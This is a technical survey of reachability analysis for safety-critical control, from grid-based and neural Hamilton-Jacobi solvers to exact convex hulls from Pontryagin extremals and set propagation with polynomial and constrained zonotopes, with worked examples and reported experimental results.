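The standard numerical method stores the value function V on a grid of states and moves it forward in small time steps. With 100 points per dimension and eight bytes per point, a three-dimensional grid takes 8 megabytes and a six-dimensional grid takes 8 terabytes. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five dimensions. For systems that split into independent parts, they reconstruct the full solution exactly from the solutions for the parts.

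Few machines split so cleanly, but many have parts that share only some variables. The Dubins car, a simple vehicle model with constant speed v, follows

px' = v·cos θ, py' = v·sin θ, θ' = u.

The pairs (px, θ) and (py, θ) share the heading and the steering, but each evolves independently of the other position. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, compute a set for each pair and combine them. Their obstacle is the square where the strips |px| ≤ 0.5 and |py| ≤ 0.5 overlap. The car is outside the square at the final time if it is outside either strip, so a steering plan that works for one pair is enough. A collision at that time is therefore unavoidable from exactly the states that lie in both two-dimensional sets. With 251 points per dimension, the full computation took about 80 minutes and the split one about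 30 seconds, and the two results were indistinguishable.

The same intersection fails for reaching a goal square, because the two parts may need different inputs. For example, let x' = u and y' = −u with u between −1 and 1, starting from (1, 1). Within one unit of time, u = −1 brings x to zero and u = 1 brings y to zero, but no input does both, so the intersection wrongly includes this starting point. If the parts have separate inputs, the intersection is exact for goals too.

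Tubes are harder to reconstruct, because a trajectory may enter the two strips at different times without ever being in the square. Chen and colleagues therefore reconstruct the set for each arrival time and take the union, which gives the exact tube of unavoidable collisions if none of those sets is empty. When one disturbance acts on both parts, the calculation assumes the worst case for each part separately. This makes the set too large, which is safe when the set represents an obstacle. They applied the method to models of quadrotors (helicopters with four rotors) with six and ten state variables.

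"Exact" means here that the reconstruction adds no error. The low-dimensional grids still have theirs.

### The Hopf formula

The Hopf formula gives V at one state and time without any grid. *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2016) uses it for equations of the form ∂V/∂t + K(∇V) = 0, where K is continuous and depends only on the gradient, and the starting function g is convex. Then

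V(x, t) = max over p of [ p·x − g*(p) − t·K(p) ], with g*(p) = max over y of [ p·y − g(y) ].

In the example x' = w, K(p) = |p|. The function g*(p) equals r when |p| ≤ 1 and is infinite otherwise. The formula therefore maximises p·x − t·|p| − r over p between −1 and 1, and gives max(|x| − t, 0) − r, as before. In n dimensions the maximisation is over the n components of p. Each state is solved separately, so a computer can evaluate many states in parallel or only the few it needs.

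Linear systems x' = Ax + Bu do not satisfy the condition directly, because the drift Ax depends on the state. Replacing x with the state that the drift alone would lead to at the final time removes this dependence, and an integral over time replaces t·K(p). *A Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Optimal Coordination of Heterogeneous Multiple Vehicle Systems* (2020) approximates that integral with a weighted sum over a finite set of times, so numerical error enters there and in the search for p. With an adversary, the function being maximized over p may also have several peaks. A search that stops at a lower peak returns a value that is too small, which makes the computed set too large. This is harmless if the set contains dangerous states to avoid, but not if it is supposed to contain only states from which a goal is reachable.

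The Hamiltonian of a nonlinear system generally depends on the state in a way that no such shift removes. *Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* (2017) applies the formula to pursuit and evasion but leaves certain classes of nonlinear systems to future work. Sutavani and Vaidya report that later researchers linearised nonlinear pursuit models and applied the formula to the result, often without rigorous guarantees.

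Linearising a system can make dangerous starting states look safe. For x' = x², with x ≥ 1 unsafe and a horizon of 1, the true solution is x0/(1 − x0·t), so every start from 0.5 upwards is dangerous. Linearising at x = 1 gives x' = 2x − 1, which moves the boundary to 0.568. An exact formula applied to this linear model would label the starts between 0.5 and 0.568 safe, although they all lead to a violation. Treating the linearisation error as a disturbance restores the guarantee but moves the boundary to about 0.42, so safe starts between 0.42 and 0.5 are labelled dangerous.

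Sutavani and Vaidya use a better change of coordinates. For x' = −x + x², the variable z = x/(1 − x) follows z' = −z exactly, as long as x < 1. Such coordinates are Koopman eigenfunctions. A control input added to the original equation is multiplied by 1/(1 − x)² in the new one. This factor still depends on the state, and lies between 0.69 and 1.56 for x between −0.2 and 0.2. Replacing such factors with constant upper and lower bounds gives two values that bracket the true one, and therefore an outer and an inner approximation of the backward reachable set. The proof assumes that the coordinates are exact, but in practice a program has to approximate them. It also requires the global optimum of the search over p, which may have several peaks.

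### Neural solvers

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes the state and the remaining time as inputs and returns V. Training needs no examples of correct values. It samples random states and times, computes the network's derivatives, and reduces the residual, which is the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. Training begins near t = 0, where V is known, and gradually extends the horizon. Memory use no longer depends directly on a grid, but a small average residual at sampled points does not guarantee anything about the points in between. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) addresses the problem of attaching guarantees to DeepReach's results.

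The sign of the residual affects whether the learned set leaves out reachable states. Suppose a network has learned V = max(|x| − 0.9t, 0) − r for the system x' = w with |w| ≤ 1. Near the boundary, V falls at rate 0.9 but the equation requires a rate of 1, so the residual is 0.1. The learned set, |x| ≤ r + 0.9t, leaves out a strip of width 0.1t on each side. Accepting every state with V ≤ 0.1t gives |x| ≤ r + t, which includes both strips.

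Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove that if the residual lies between −ε2 and ε2 everywhere, and the network's error at t = 0 is at most ε1, then the true value is within ε = ε1 + ε2·t of the learned one. The states where the learned value is at most −ε form an inner approximation of the reachable set, and those where it is at most ε form an enclosure.

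The hard part is proving a bound for every state and time. Solanki and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for a point where the residual exceeds the proposed bound. If it finds one, training continues with extra samples nearby. If it proves that no such point exists, the bound holds throughout the region. They tested the loop over one unit of time on a double integrator, a point mass whose state is its position and velocity and whose input is its acceleration. The network had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. The solver certified ε = 0.30 in 1,367 seconds, found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds, and certified 0.27 after retraining. The best certified value was 0.243, which took another 5,537 seconds, and further training failed to reach 0.2187. These errors are large, since the function describing the initial disc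 only falls to −0.5 at the centre. The rule applies in any number of dimensions, but the proof was slow even for two.

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) derives similar bounds for the equation without an adversary and checks them with α,β-CROWN, a tool that bounds the outputs of neural networks. Larger networks gave better certified bounds but took longer to verify, and certification in higher dimensions remains difficult.

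Other researchers try to ensure that the remaining errors enlarge the unsafe set rather than shrink it. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) builds the network so that V can never exceed g, and penalises residuals above −ε, where ε is a chosen margin. Labelling every state unsafe satisfies both conditions, and without a further penalty the network did so. The exact solution of the shifted equation lies at most ε·t below the true value, so its unsafe set always contains the true one. If the residual is at most −ε everywhere and the real Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by no more than ε, the learned set also contains the true one despite the modelling error.

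A trained network only approximates that solution. On a six-dimensional model of two aircraft, the rate of unsafe states labelled safe was 0.06%, against 1.23% for DeepReach and 1.96% for MADR, a variant that adds training targets from MPC. For each system, Givens and colleagues also estimated the residual bound from 200,000 samples. The estimate covers 99% of the sampled region with 99.9% confidence, whereas their containment theorem needs all of it. They then used the learned values as safety filters for controllers that simply fly or drive straight ahead:

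| System | Dimensions | Collisions without a filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Three cooperating vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor near a cylinder | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

Nobody had verified that the starting states were safe, so some of these collisions may have been unavoidable.

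*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the gradient of V, which networks learn badly where V has kinks. It works in discrete time and computes the value at each step from the values at the next. When the inputs enter linearly and have fixed limits, the best input in continuous time is at a limit, a property called bang-bang control that also appears in Pontryagin's principle. The method therefore simulates one step with each input at its upper and lower limits, and uses the better choice as a training target for a policy network. It trains one time window at a time, starting from the last, and freezes each window before moving to the previous one.

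In a test where two cars had to pass each other at a bottleneck within eight seconds, the learned policy succeeded from 99.7% of typical starts, compared with 2.5% for a variant of DeepReach that uses MPC and 3.5% for a reinforcement-learning method. For a 13-dimensional quadrotor flying through a gate, the policy succeeded from only 4.8% of random starts, but gravity alone makes success impossible from most of them, and the other methods stayed below 1%. Feng and colleagues also solved problems with 40 and 80 dimensions. The 80-dimensional system splits into simple parts, so a true solution was available for comparison. On that system, the rate of false positives (errors on the optimistic side) was 2.1%, about the same as for the DeepReach variant.

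The certificates in this work are statistical and allow for some unsafe states. With very high confidence, they bound the violation rate within a part of the learned safe set at 1%. For the quadrotor, the certified part covered 3.65% of the state space. The method also does not converge to the exact discrete-time solution, because it allows only extreme inputs. For example, a system that moves one unit per step at full input could stay in a gap 0.8 wide with zero input, but not if it must always use full input. On a small physical car, the learned filter completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, while the unfiltered controller crashed three times in its first lap.

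### Controllers that see the state imperfectly

The equation assumes that the control depends on the true state. A controller that relies on a camera has only an estimate of that state, and finding the best control from an estimate is a different and harder game. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids this game by fixing the controller π first. With a bounded estimation error e, the closed loop is x' = f(x, π(x + e), w). Only e and w can still vary, so both act as disturbances, and H becomes a minimum over the two.

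For a simple control law, this minimum has an exact formula. Lin and colleagues applied it to an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second, using a neural network to estimate its position and heading from camera images. States more than 10 metres from the centreline are unsafe. On a grid with 101 points in each of three dimensions, the computation for a 20-second horizon took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. The starting state was safe for all errors within bounds that covered 99.68% of the errors observed on test images. With bounds covering 99.7%, the original control gains failed, but the same analysis identified other gains that remained safe.

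When the controller is a neural network, minimising exactly is impractical. Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the network's output at each grid point for all permitted errors, then let the adversary choose any input within those bounds, which can only enlarge the unsafe set. They tested this on a rover whose position estimate drifts while its headlights are off, using 100 grid points in each of three state dimensions and in time. Bounding the network took about 30 minutes, and solving the equation took about 20 seconds. The unsafe set was larger for the network than for the MPC controller it imitated, partly because the network copied it imperfectly and partly because the bounds were loose. For the MPC controller, 10,000 random simulations from every grid state missed many of the unsafe states found by solving the equation.

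In a simplified rover problem, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates enclosures. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Part of that gap comes from the NNV set-up they used, which wraps the set in a box after every step. Also, NNV computes an enclosure, while their method computes a solution on a grid, and its rigorous bounds on the network's output do not cover the grid solver's error.

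## Exact convex hulls from extremal trajectories

Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Exact characterization of the convex hulls of reachable sets*, work with individual trajectories instead of a value function on a grid. They prove that, for many nonlinear systems with disturbances, one trajectory per direction in state space is enough to determine the convex hull of the reachable set. These trajectories all solve the same ordinary differential equation, so there is no need to search over disturbance signals. The extended version, *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (*IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, December 2025), allows uncertain initial states, tightens the error bound and relaxes some assumptions.

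### The theorem

The system is

x' = f(t, x) + g(t, x)·w, with x(0) in X0 and w(t) in W.

The state and the disturbance both have n components, so g is an n-by-n matrix. If the system has a feedback controller, f includes it. The theorem adds a second vector with n components, the adjoint p. For any unit vector d0, the augmented equation is

x' = f(t, x) + g(t, x)·w,

p' = −(∂f/∂x + ∂(g·w)/∂x)ᵀ·p.

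At every moment, w is the point of W that lies furthest in the direction g(t, x)ᵀ·p. The adjoint starts at p(0) = d0, and the state starts at the point of X0 that lies furthest in the direction d0. Nothing in this equation is unknown, so an ordinary numerical integrator can solve it. If F(d0, t) is the resulting state at time t, then

hull of R(t) = hull of { F(d0, t) : d0 any unit vector }

at every time t up to the horizon. The theorem has four assumptions:

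1. f has continuous first derivatives, and both f and these derivatives are Lipschitz.
2. g is similarly smooth, and the matrix g(t, x) is invertible at every time and state.
3. W is bounded and closed, with a smooth boundary that curves outwards everywhere. Balls and ellipsoids qualify, but boxes do not.
4. X0 is either a single point or a set of the same kind as W.

The Lipschitz condition in the first assumption is mild. If f is twice continuously differentiable, one can satisfy the condition by multiplying f by a function that equals 1 on the region of interest and falls smoothly to zero far away. The smoothness condition excludes some common models, including controllers with ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) and so have a slope that jumps at zero. The second assumption requires as many disturbances as states, and most mechanical systems have fewer.

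### Why one equation is enough

The proof starts with the search for the reachable state that lies furthest in a chosen direction, and ends by removing the search.

1. Choose a direction d and a final time T, and look for the disturbance that makes d·x(T) as large as possible. Every reachable state on the boundary of the hull is the answer for some d, and the hull of these states is the whole hull.

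2. Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that any such optimal disturbance must satisfy. There must be an adjoint p that follows the equation above and ends at p(T) = d, and at almost every moment w must maximise p·(g·w) over W. The adjoint measures influence: a small push δ to the state at time t changes d·x(T) by about p(t)·δ. The worst disturbance therefore always pushes as far as it can along p. If the starting state is uncertain, the worst one is the point of X0 furthest along p(0). A trajectory that satisfies these conditions is an extremal.

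3. The adjoint is never zero. Its equation is linear, so if p were zero at one moment it would be zero at all times, which contradicts p(T) = d. Since g is invertible, gᵀ·p is not zero either. A set whose boundary curves everywhere has exactly one furthest point in any direction, so p determines w.

4. The remaining difficulty is that the conditions fix the adjoint at the end of the trajectory and the state at the beginning. For a given d, one would have to guess p(0), integrate forwards, compare p(T) with d and correct the guess. This is a boundary-value problem. It is expensive to solve for many directions, and the solver may settle on a trajectory that is only locally the best, which would make the computed hull too small.

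5. Lew and colleagues avoid the boundary-value problem by letting d0 range over all directions without fixing d. The equation for p is linear, and w depends only on the direction of p, so doubling p(0) leaves the trajectory of the state unchanged. All extremals therefore appear among the solutions that start from unit vectors. Some of these solutions may end inside the hull, but they do no harm, because each one follows a permitted disturbance and ends in a reachable state. The set of end points thus contains every state needed to build the hull, and no unreachable ones, so the two hulls are equal.

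The number of unknowns in the search has dropped from infinitely many for a whole disturbance signal to n for p(0), and then to zero. The same solutions, integrated once up to T, also give the hull at every earlier time. A controller needs these hulls because its constraints apply over the whole horizon.

### Two systems worked by hand

Suppose x' = −x + w, starting from zero, with w in a ball of radius r. The matrix of derivatives of f is minus the identity, so p' = p and p(t) = e^t·d0. The adjoint grows but never turns. The worst disturbance is the constant r·d0, and the solution is

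F(d0, t) = r(1 − e^(−t))·d0.

These points form a sphere as d0 ranges over all unit vectors, so their convex hull is the ball of radius r(1 − e^(−t)). At t = 1, the radius is about 0.632r. Linear systems with convex initial and disturbance sets have convex reachable sets, so the hull here equals the reachable set.

The adjoint changes direction when one state drives another. Let x1' = x2 + w1 and x2' = w2, starting from zero, with (w1, w2) in the unit disc. Then p1 is constant and p2' = −p1. Maximizing x1 at t = 1 requires the adjoint to end at (1, 0), so p(t) = (1, 1 − t). The disturbance starts at 45 degrees, pushing both states equally, because a push on x2 has one second to move x1. It then turns gradually until it pushes x1 alone at t = 1. This brings x1 to 1.148, while the best constant disturbance reaches 1.118.

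In this example, p does not depend on x, so the adjoint that leads to a chosen final direction can be calculated in advance. Lew and colleagues show that their equation then reduces to a formula that Kurzhanski and Varaiya published in 2000 for linear systems. *Input Matrix Optimization for Desired Reachable Set Warping of Linear Systems* (2026) also uses Pontryagin's principle to find the boundary of a linear system's reachable set. The theorem matters mainly for nonlinear systems, because there p depends on the state's trajectory, whose end is not known in advance.

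### From the theorem to a computed set

A computer can integrate the equation from only finitely many directions. Every end point is reachable, apart from integration error, so the hull of the end points is an inner approximation of the true hull. It may not lie inside the reachable set itself, because it may cover holes in that set.

In the two-dimensional ball example, M evenly spaced directions give a regular polygon inscribed in a disc of radius R. The largest gap between the polygon and the disc is R(1 − cos(π/M)), which is 4.9% of the radius for ten directions and 0.05% for a hundred.

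Lew and colleagues give two bounds on this gap. Both depend on δ, the largest distance from any unit vector to the nearest sampled one. The bound in the conference paper is L·δ, where L limits how quickly the end point moves as the starting direction changes. In the example with a hundred directions, it is 3.1% of the radius, about 60 times the true gap. The bound in the extended version is

½(L + H)·δ²,

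where H limits how quickly the derivative of the end point changes. The square appears because the hull has a smooth boundary. Between two sampled end points, the boundary departs from its tangent plane only by an amount proportional to the square of the distance. Padding the computed hull by this bound restores an enclosure.

The enclosure is rigorous only if L and H are true upper bounds, which are hard to obtain in practice. Lew and colleagues estimate L and H from 100,000 samples for their spacecraft test. The largest sampled value cannot exceed the true maximum, so this kind of estimate tends to be slightly too small. The bound also does not include the numerical integrator's error.

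The number of directions required also limits the method. Covering the unit sphere in n dimensions to within δ takes a number of points proportional to (1/δ)^(n−1). With the quadratic bound, achieving an error of ε takes about (1/ε)^((n−1)/2) directions, ignoring constants. For ε = 0.01, this is about a hundred directions in three dimensions, a million in seven and a billion in ten. Lew and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to get accurate results for high-dimensional systems in reasonable time.

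### Why random disturbances do badly

The obvious alternative is to simulate the system many times with random starting states and disturbances and take the convex hull of the results, as Lew's earlier algorithm RandUP does. RandUP works with any simulator and runs easily in parallel, but disturbances that change over time are harder to handle because each time step adds new random variables.

The system x' = w, with one state that starts at 0 and w between −1 and 1, can reach any point in the interval from −1 to 1 after one second. If a program draws a new w uniformly at each of N steps, the draws mostly cancel, and the end point has a standard deviation of 1/√(3N). The furthest of 100,000 runs will typically reach about 0.6 with 16 steps and about 0.25 with 100 steps, so a finer time step makes the estimate worse. The augmented equation has only two starting directions for this system,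 +1 and −1, and the two solutions end exactly at 1 and −1.

Even without disturbances, random sampling needs many runs. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara et al., 2026) studies systems in which only the starting state is uncertain. Many sampling methods guarantee only that the part of the reachable set they miss has a small probability, but that part can still extend far beyond the estimate. Liu and colleagues aim to recover the set itself, so they require a small Hausdorff distance between the estimate and the true set. This is impossible if the initial set can be arbitrarily thin in places. They therefore assume that it cannot, that the sampling density has a positive lower bound, and that the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L.

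Under these conditions, (e^(LT)/r)^n samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are enough for every reachable state to lie within r of an estimate that contains all the samples. No estimator based on independent samples can do much better in the worst case. For example, if the initial set has the volume of a unit ball, LT = 1, and the user wants an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the lower bound is about 210 samples in two dimensions and 7.3 million in six.

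The lower bound does not apply to samples that depend on earlier results. Liu and colleagues tested such a method, an adversarial heuristic by Lew and Pavone that moves the starting states towards informative end points. On a simulated robot arm with several links, it was more accurate than uniform sampling for the same number of runs, but its accuracy still degraded with dimension in much the same way. Extremal trajectories lower the dimension of the sampled space from n to n − 1 and remove the time steps from the count, but the growth is still exponential.

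### Boxes and missing disturbances

Engineers often know only a separate limit for each disturbance, which makes W a box. If the adjoint is perpendicular to one of the box's faces, every point of that face is equally far in the adjoint's direction, so the worst disturbance isn't unique.

Lew and colleagues replace the box with two rounded sets, one inside it and one containing it. For limits of ±1, the inner set is where the sum of |wi|^λ is at most 1, and the outer set is the inner set enlarged by the factor n^(1/λ). In three dimensions, the enlargement is 5.6% for λ = 20 and 1.1% for λ = 100. Applying the theorem to the inner set gives an inner approximation of the true hull, and applying it to the outer set gives an enclosure. Both converge to the true hull as λ increases.

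The proof of this result assumes that the rounded boxes have positive curvature everywhere, but for λ above 2 the curvature is zero at the middle of each face. For example, the curve x⁴ + y⁴ = 1 is approximately x = 1 − y⁴/4 near (1, 0). The worst disturbance is still unique there, but it is not a smooth function of the adjoint, so the argument that the augmented equation has a unique solution needs an extra step.

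When there are fewer disturbances than states, Lew and colleagues add small artificial disturbances, scaled by a factor ε, until there are as many disturbances as states. The real disturbances must act in independent directions, and the enlarged disturbance set must reduce to the original one when the artificial components are left out. The resulting hull always contains the true one, with an error of at most a constant times ε.

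Suppose the disturbance in the second example above acts only on x2, so x1' = x2 and x2' = w with w between −1 and 1. The furthest x1 can go in one second is exactly 0.5. Adding an artificial disturbance of size ε to the first equation raises this maximum to 0.517 for ε = 0.1 and 0.5003 for ε = 0.01. Setting ε = 1 recovers the earlier system, whose maximum is 1.148.

A small ε makes the equation harder to integrate. The artificial disturbance smooths the jump that the worst w would otherwise make from one limit to the other when p2 changes sign, but most of the change takes place within a time of about 2ε. The integrator needs small or adaptive steps to resolve this interval. Large values of λ cause the same problem.

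Lew and colleagues checked both relaxations on the Dubins car, with a speed of 0.5 and a constant turning rate of 0.5 for six seconds. They ran one test with a box-shaped disturbance on all three states and another with a round disturbance on only the first position coordinate and the heading. The computed hulls converged as λ increased and as ε decreased.

For some linear systems with a single bounded input, no relaxation is necessary. Nguyen, Cortés and Kramer (2026) prove in *Reachability Analysis for Design Optimization* that any input leading to a corner or curved edge of the reachable set is always at one of its limits. If the system has two states and its matrix has two different real eigenvalues, the input switches between limits at most once. The exact boundary then consists of two curves, each traced by varying the switching time. The formula takes little computation to evaluate,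 which suits its intended use of including limits on manoeuvrability in aircraft design. It does not extend to more states or inputs, and the input may switch more often in systems that oscillate.

### A neural network in the loop

Lew and colleagues' first main experiment uses a two-state system, x' = Ax + B·π(x) + w, where π is a neural network. The network comes from an earlier study and originally had ReLU units. To satisfy the smoothness assumption, Lew and colleagues replaced these with Softplus units, which compute ln(1 + e^(βz))/β.

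Softplus differs from ReLU by at most 0.69/β, so a larger β brings them closer. However, the slope of Softplus changes at a rate of up to β/4, so a larger β can also increase H and therefore the padding. A hull for the smoothed network gives no guarantee for the original network unless the disturbance set is enlarged to cover the difference between them.

The test covered four seconds in 16 steps, with an ellipse of starting states and a disc of disturbances. Lew and colleagues computed the hulls from 1,000 directions, then simulated 100,000 random disturbance signals. All the trajectories stayed inside the hulls. Because random signals seldom drive the state near the boundary, this check is rather weak and would reveal only a large error.

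The extremal method was orders of magnitude more accurate than RandUP for the same number of samples, and orders of magnitude faster for the same accuracy. The reference solution came from the extremal method itself, run with 10,000 directions, so the comparison relies on the theorem being correct. ReachLP, which computes enclosures using linear programs, greatly overestimated the sets and did not show that the closed loop is stable. Lew and colleagues had given it an advantage by using boxes of starting states and disturbances that lay inside the sets used for the other methods. However, ReachLP's sets are guaranteed enclosures, unlike the unpadded extremal hulls, and Lew and colleagues note that other tools may be tighter than ReachLP.

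### Steering a spacecraft

In the second experiment, MPC turns a spacecraft to a desired orientation despite an unknown torque. The state has four components for orientation and three for angular velocity. Lew and colleagues choose the control law u = ū(t) + Kω, where ω is the angular velocity, K is a fixed gain and ū is the plan that the optimiser adjusts. Orientation then does not affect angular velocity, so the reachability problem has only three dimensions, with three disturbances.

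The angular velocity and the torque must both stay between −0.1 and 0.1 on every axis. These limits are convex, so enforcing them on the convex hull is no stricter than enforcing them on the reachable set itself. The optimiser integrates the augmented equation from 50 directions and requires every trajectory to satisfy the limits, tightened by the padding. It plans over ten seconds in one-second steps and improves the previous plan once per control period. The Python implementation replans about 20 times a second.

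In 100 runs with random starting states and disturbances, the spacecraft always reached the desired orientation without breaking a limit, and the optimisation always had a solution. With no violations in 100 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The runs also do not test the worst disturbance, and the optimiser checks the limits only at the one-second steps. For these reasons, and because the padding constants are estimated, the experiment supports the method but does not prove that the controller is safe.

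For one planned control signal, Lew and colleagues compared three ways to estimate the reachable sets:

| Method | Time per estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with a Lipschitz bound on the linearization error | 35 microseconds | far too large; the plan would appear to break the limits |
| Random sampling | 150 microseconds | far too small |
| Extremal trajectories | 350 microseconds | close to the true hull |

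The extremal method is the slowest of the three here, taking ten times as long as the Lipschitz bound. The extra computation makes the controller less cautious by letting it accept safe plans that the Lipschitz bound would rule out.

### When the hull is too large

The reachable set of a planar robot arm with three links is a ring, and *Uniform Sampling from the Reachable Set Using Optimal Transport* (2025) found that convex hulls overestimate it. Sampling more directions does not remove this overestimate.

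Lew and colleagues suggest splitting the sphere of directions into regions, computing a hull for each and taking the union, but this can leave out reachable states. In the ball example in two dimensions, four quarters of the circle give four caps along the rim, and the union omits the square between them, which is 64% of the disc. Splitting the initial set into smaller balls that cover it avoids this problem, but it does not help if the holes in the reachable set come from the disturbance.

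Other optimal-control methods try to compute the reachable set itself. Baier and Gerdts's 2009 method covers the state space with a grid and searches for the reachable state closest to each grid point. It can find holes in the set, but it needs one nonconvex optimisation per grid point, and if a search stops at a local optimum, a reachable grid point may look unreachable. Krener and Schättler characterised reachable sets exactly, but only over short times, in up to four dimensions and with a single input. Gornov and colleagues traced the boundary in three dimensions by solving boundary-value problems like those in the proof above.

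Sometimes the reachable set is convex, and the hull is then exact in the strictest sense. Reißig (2007), in *Convexity of reachable sets of nonlinear ordinary differential equations*, gives conditions for systems without disturbances that start from a ball of radius r. The reachable set at time t is convex if

r·M2·(e^(M1·t) − 1)/M1 ≤ 1.

Here M2 bounds how quickly the Jacobian of f changes with the state. M1 bounds how quickly neighbouring trajectories move apart, and is at least 2μ+ − μ−, where μ+ and μ− are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the Jacobian. For a linear system M2 is zero, so a ball of any size is allowed. The bound on the radius cannot be improved using these constants alone, because for any larger radius some system with the same constants has a nonconvex reachable set.

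For an undamped pendulum with a natural frequency of 1, the formula allows a radius of 0.157 at t = 1. Reißig also proves a necessary and sufficient condition, but it involves the solutions of the system. For the pendulum, it allows a radius of at least 0.355, which corresponds to starting angles up to about 20 degrees to either side. At t = 1.5, the two radii are only 0.034 and 0.087.

When the reachable set is convex, the extremal trajectories also give an outer enclosure that needs no padding constants. At the end of each trajectory from the boundary of the initial ball, the adjoint is perpendicular to the boundary of the reachable set, so the whole set lies on one side of a known plane. Together, these planes enclose the set. For the disc and ten directions, the inner polygon falls 4.9% short of the true radius and the outer one exceeds it by 5.1%. If the reachable set isn't convex, some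 extremals end inside the hull, and their planes would cut off reachable states.

For systems with inputs or disturbances, results of Pliś and Łojasiewicz show that the reachable set is convex for a short enough time, under suitable convexity conditions. Polyak proved that it is also convex for a fixed time if the total energy of the input is small enough. Reißig notes that these bounds can be too small to be useful.

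### Extremals as training data and as routes

The same principle can locate the boundary of a safe set. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) look for trajectories that only just avoid a violation. They show that, under smoothness conditions, such a trajectory must touch the edge of the safe set with its velocity parallel to the edge. Their method finds points on the edge that satisfy this condition, sets the adjoint perpendicular to the edge there, and integrates the state and adjoint backwards in time.

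For a car with braking limited to 1 that must not pass a wall at x = 0, the condition means that the car reaches the wall at speed zero. Integrating backwards with full braking gives x = −v²/2, so the car's distance from the wall is exactly its stopping distance at speed v. The smoothness conditions matter because a system with x' = u can reach the edge at full speed and reverse instantly, and the method would miss this trajectory.

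Dallas and colleagues add these boundary trajectories to the training data for DeepReach, whose random samples seldom lie close to the boundary. They generate the trajectories with ChReach, the software library based on the theorem. They test the method on a racing car with eight state variables, where the filter corrects a human driver's steering and acceleration near the limit of tyre grip. In simulation and on a real car, the extra data made training converge faster and reduced the failure rate. The filter runs in about 3 milliseconds. Its safe set is still a trained approximation, so the theorem does not guarantee that it is exact.

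*Reachability-based Approach to Point-to-Point Steering Problem* (2025) uses extremals to find every state that a system can pass through while going from a given start to a given target in a fixed time. Under its assumptions, a state belongs to this set exactly when a forward extremal from the start and a backward extremal from the target meet there and their durations add up to the fixed time.

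## Exact propagation of sets in discrete time

In discrete time, a program computes reachable sets by applying the map x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)) to the current set of states and repeating, with no differential equation to solve. Apart from rounding, the result is exact for any number of steps if the family of sets that the program can store is closed under the map, meaning that the image of every set in the family is also in the family. The initial set and the disturbance set must belong to the family too.

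Zonotopes are closed under linear maps and the addition of disturbances, but not under squaring, which bends a straight segment into the parabola arc from earlier. Richer families of sets are closed under polynomial maps and piecewise-linear maps, including ReLU neural networks, but their descriptions grow at every step and extracting answers from them gets harder.

### Polynomial maps

A polynomial zonotope has generators like a zonotope, but multiplies each one by a product of powers of the factors. Its points are

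c + Σ α1^(e1i) · … · αp^(epi) · g_i,

where every factor αk lies between −1 and 1 and the exponents are whole numbers. The parabola arc needs only two generators, (1, 0) multiplied by a and (0, 1) multiplied by a².

Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, store only the terms that occur, along with a table of their exponents. An older format reserved a generator for every combination of factors up to a chosen degree. For a one-dimensional set whose single term multiplies 19 factors by the tenth power of another, the older format needs 30,045,015 generators and the sparse format needs one.

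The map f(x) = x − x² on the interval from 0 to 0.5 shows the method at work. Every starting state is x = 0.25 + 0.25a, with a between −1 and 1. Substituting this into the map gives

0.1875 + 0.125a − 0.0625a²,

which is exactly the image. Substituting the result into the map again gives

0.15234375 + 0.078125a − 0.0546875a² + 0.015625a³ − 0.00390625a⁴.

At a = −1 this equals 0, and at a = 1 it equals 0.1875, the true range after two steps. The degree doubles at every step, so it is 1,024 after ten steps and over a million after twenty. The extra terms are unnecessary in one dimension, where two end points describe an interval, but they are needed with two or more state variables if the image is curved.

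Bounding each term of the set's polynomial separately and adding the bounds gives a range of 0 to 0.3125 after one step, the same as conservative linearization. After two steps it gives 0 to 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.239 from linearization. Finding the true upper end requires maximising the whole polynomial over all its factors at once, which is hard when there are many factors.

The calculation is exact only because x and x² use the same factor a. Kochdumper and Althoff therefore give every factor a unique number, so the program can recognise it in later operations. Their format also allows independent generators, whose factors occur nowhere else. These are faster to compute with, but operations on them often enlarge the set.

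### Constraints on the factors

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent even a triangle. Constrained zonotopes can, because they add linear equations that the factors must satisfy. For example, if a1, a2 and a3 each lie in [−1, 1], the points (a1, a2) with a1 + a2 + a3 = −1 form a triangle, because a3 stays in its range only when a1 + a2 is zero or less. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) notes that constrained zonotopes can represent any convex polytope, and that their linear maps, sums and intersections have explicit formulas.

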